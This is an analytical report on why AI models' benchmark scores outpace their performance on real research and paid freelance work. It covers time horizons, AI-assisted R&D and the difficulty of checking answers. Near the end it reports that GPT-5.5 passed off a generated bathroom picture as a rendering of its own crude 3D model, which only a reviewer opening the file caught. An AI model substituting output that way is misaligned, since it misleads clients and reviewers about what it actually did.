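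Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match the original result. Claude Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem.

The comparison sets a high standard for the models in one respect, since the human method was in a paper because it worked, and most research ideas don't. Nobody has tested how often a skilled person with the same computing budget would find a method as good. The result also comes from a single research problem.

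In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents a less precise target, the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders may have favored work that resembled their own. Still, the outcome fits Epoch's test, in which the models could also write and run the experiments but could not produce a good method.

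### Paid work

Several benchmarks now give models tasks that people do for a living. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The table adds later results from the benchmarks' own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Work | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% | – |
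| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% | 75.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly design, video and audio | 29 hours | 4% | 15.8% |

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. They preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and rated the two equal in 14%. That model is now well behind the frontier, so current models would probably do better.

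The later figure for APEX-Agents comes from *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard of Mercor, which built the test. Mercor has revised the test since February, which may explain some of the rise.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has the most realistic tasks, because clients paid freelancers to do them. The average price of its 240 projects was $633. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three reviewers compare the model's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work.

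Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest scores. They put the three newest models in the same order as HLE does:

| Model | HLE, no tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 15.8% |

Three models would rank in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six, so the match is weak evidence that HLE scores predict how models rank on client projects. The scores clearly don't predict how often clients would accept a model's work. Claude Fable 5 answers more than half of HLE's questions correctly, but clients would reject its work on five projects out of six.

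The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% at its launch to 15.8%, partly because the test has become fairer. Early models had as little as an hour per project, while the newest have up to 24 hours, better software and a second agent that criticizes the work until it is good enough or the budget runs out.

Epoch AI has tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, even though two of them top Epoch's capabilities index.

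A score of 65% means something different for a report than for an exam. Exam questions are separate, so a model's wrong answers don't affect its right ones. But a report that meets 65% of its requirements may have a wrong number in the main chart, and then someone has to check and redo the report.

### Evidence that exam gains carry over

Mathematics is the clearest case of exam gains accompanying real achievements. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI says the model had helped solve long-standing open problems before its release. AI systems have since settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which suggests that the rising scores of 2024 and 2025 reflected more than test-taking skill in that field.

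*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons in software are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

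The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. As a result, the trend exaggerates early progress more than recent progress.

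Companies also report gains in their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose what to work on. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research.

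This estimate depends partly on benchmarks, because it uses Epoch's capabilities index. If benchmarks overstate what models can do, the index may overstate how fast they are improving. Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence behind the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

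Internal data from OpenAI and Google also suggest that models' performance on real work lags behind their performance on benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that others extrapolated from the capabilities index with the lengths of real tasks that models complete at the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Errors in METR's human completion times are far too small to explain these gaps, although the extrapolation adds its own errors. If both lengths doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind. Naam finds that the gap is growing, at least at OpenAI, so the lag may be getting longer.

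### Possible causes of the gaps

The Remote Labor Index gives the model every file it needs, so the popular explanation that models lack the context an employee has can't account for its low scores. GDPval also supplies everything, and in February its best score was 74%, compared with 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Scores on APEX-Agents have more than doubled even though it deliberately adds irrelevant files. Missing context may well hold models back in ordinary jobs, which involve half-finished files, unwritten rules and colleagues to ask, but these benchmarks don't measure by how much. Brand and Burnham note that none of their three benchmarks lets the model ask a question partway through.

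Length is a better explanation for software. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and doesn't notice its mistakes will finish only 36% of 20-step projects without an error. Consistent with this, METR found that models fail more often on longer software tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. The kind of work seems to matter there, not the length. Many projects involve images, video or 3D models, and frontier AI models still misread pictures on much easier tasks.

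The involvement of human users accounts for most of the gap between exam scores and performance in the medical study, and perhaps for much of it in the laboratory trial. It can't account for the results of the research and freelance tests, because the models worked alone in those.

The explanation that covers the most cases is that models do best where a program can check the answer. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or working code, but not for a tasteful logo or a well-chosen research question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff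 found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Remote Labor Index shows how hard automatic checking can be. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. But the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover the substitution.

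Epoch's research test fits this explanation less well, because the models had a number to improve and could measure it themselves. But each measurement was slow, expensive and noisy, and a model can't get millions of them during training, whereas it can get millions of checked answers to mathematics problems. How cheaply and reliably an answer can be checked may matter more than whether it can be checked at all.

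Exams contain only questions whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, which is the kind of task that best suits how models are trained. Exam scores would therefore be a good guide to progress in mathematics and much of programming, but would overstate progress in design, judgment and the choice of research questions. Models are also improving in those areas. A year ago METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".
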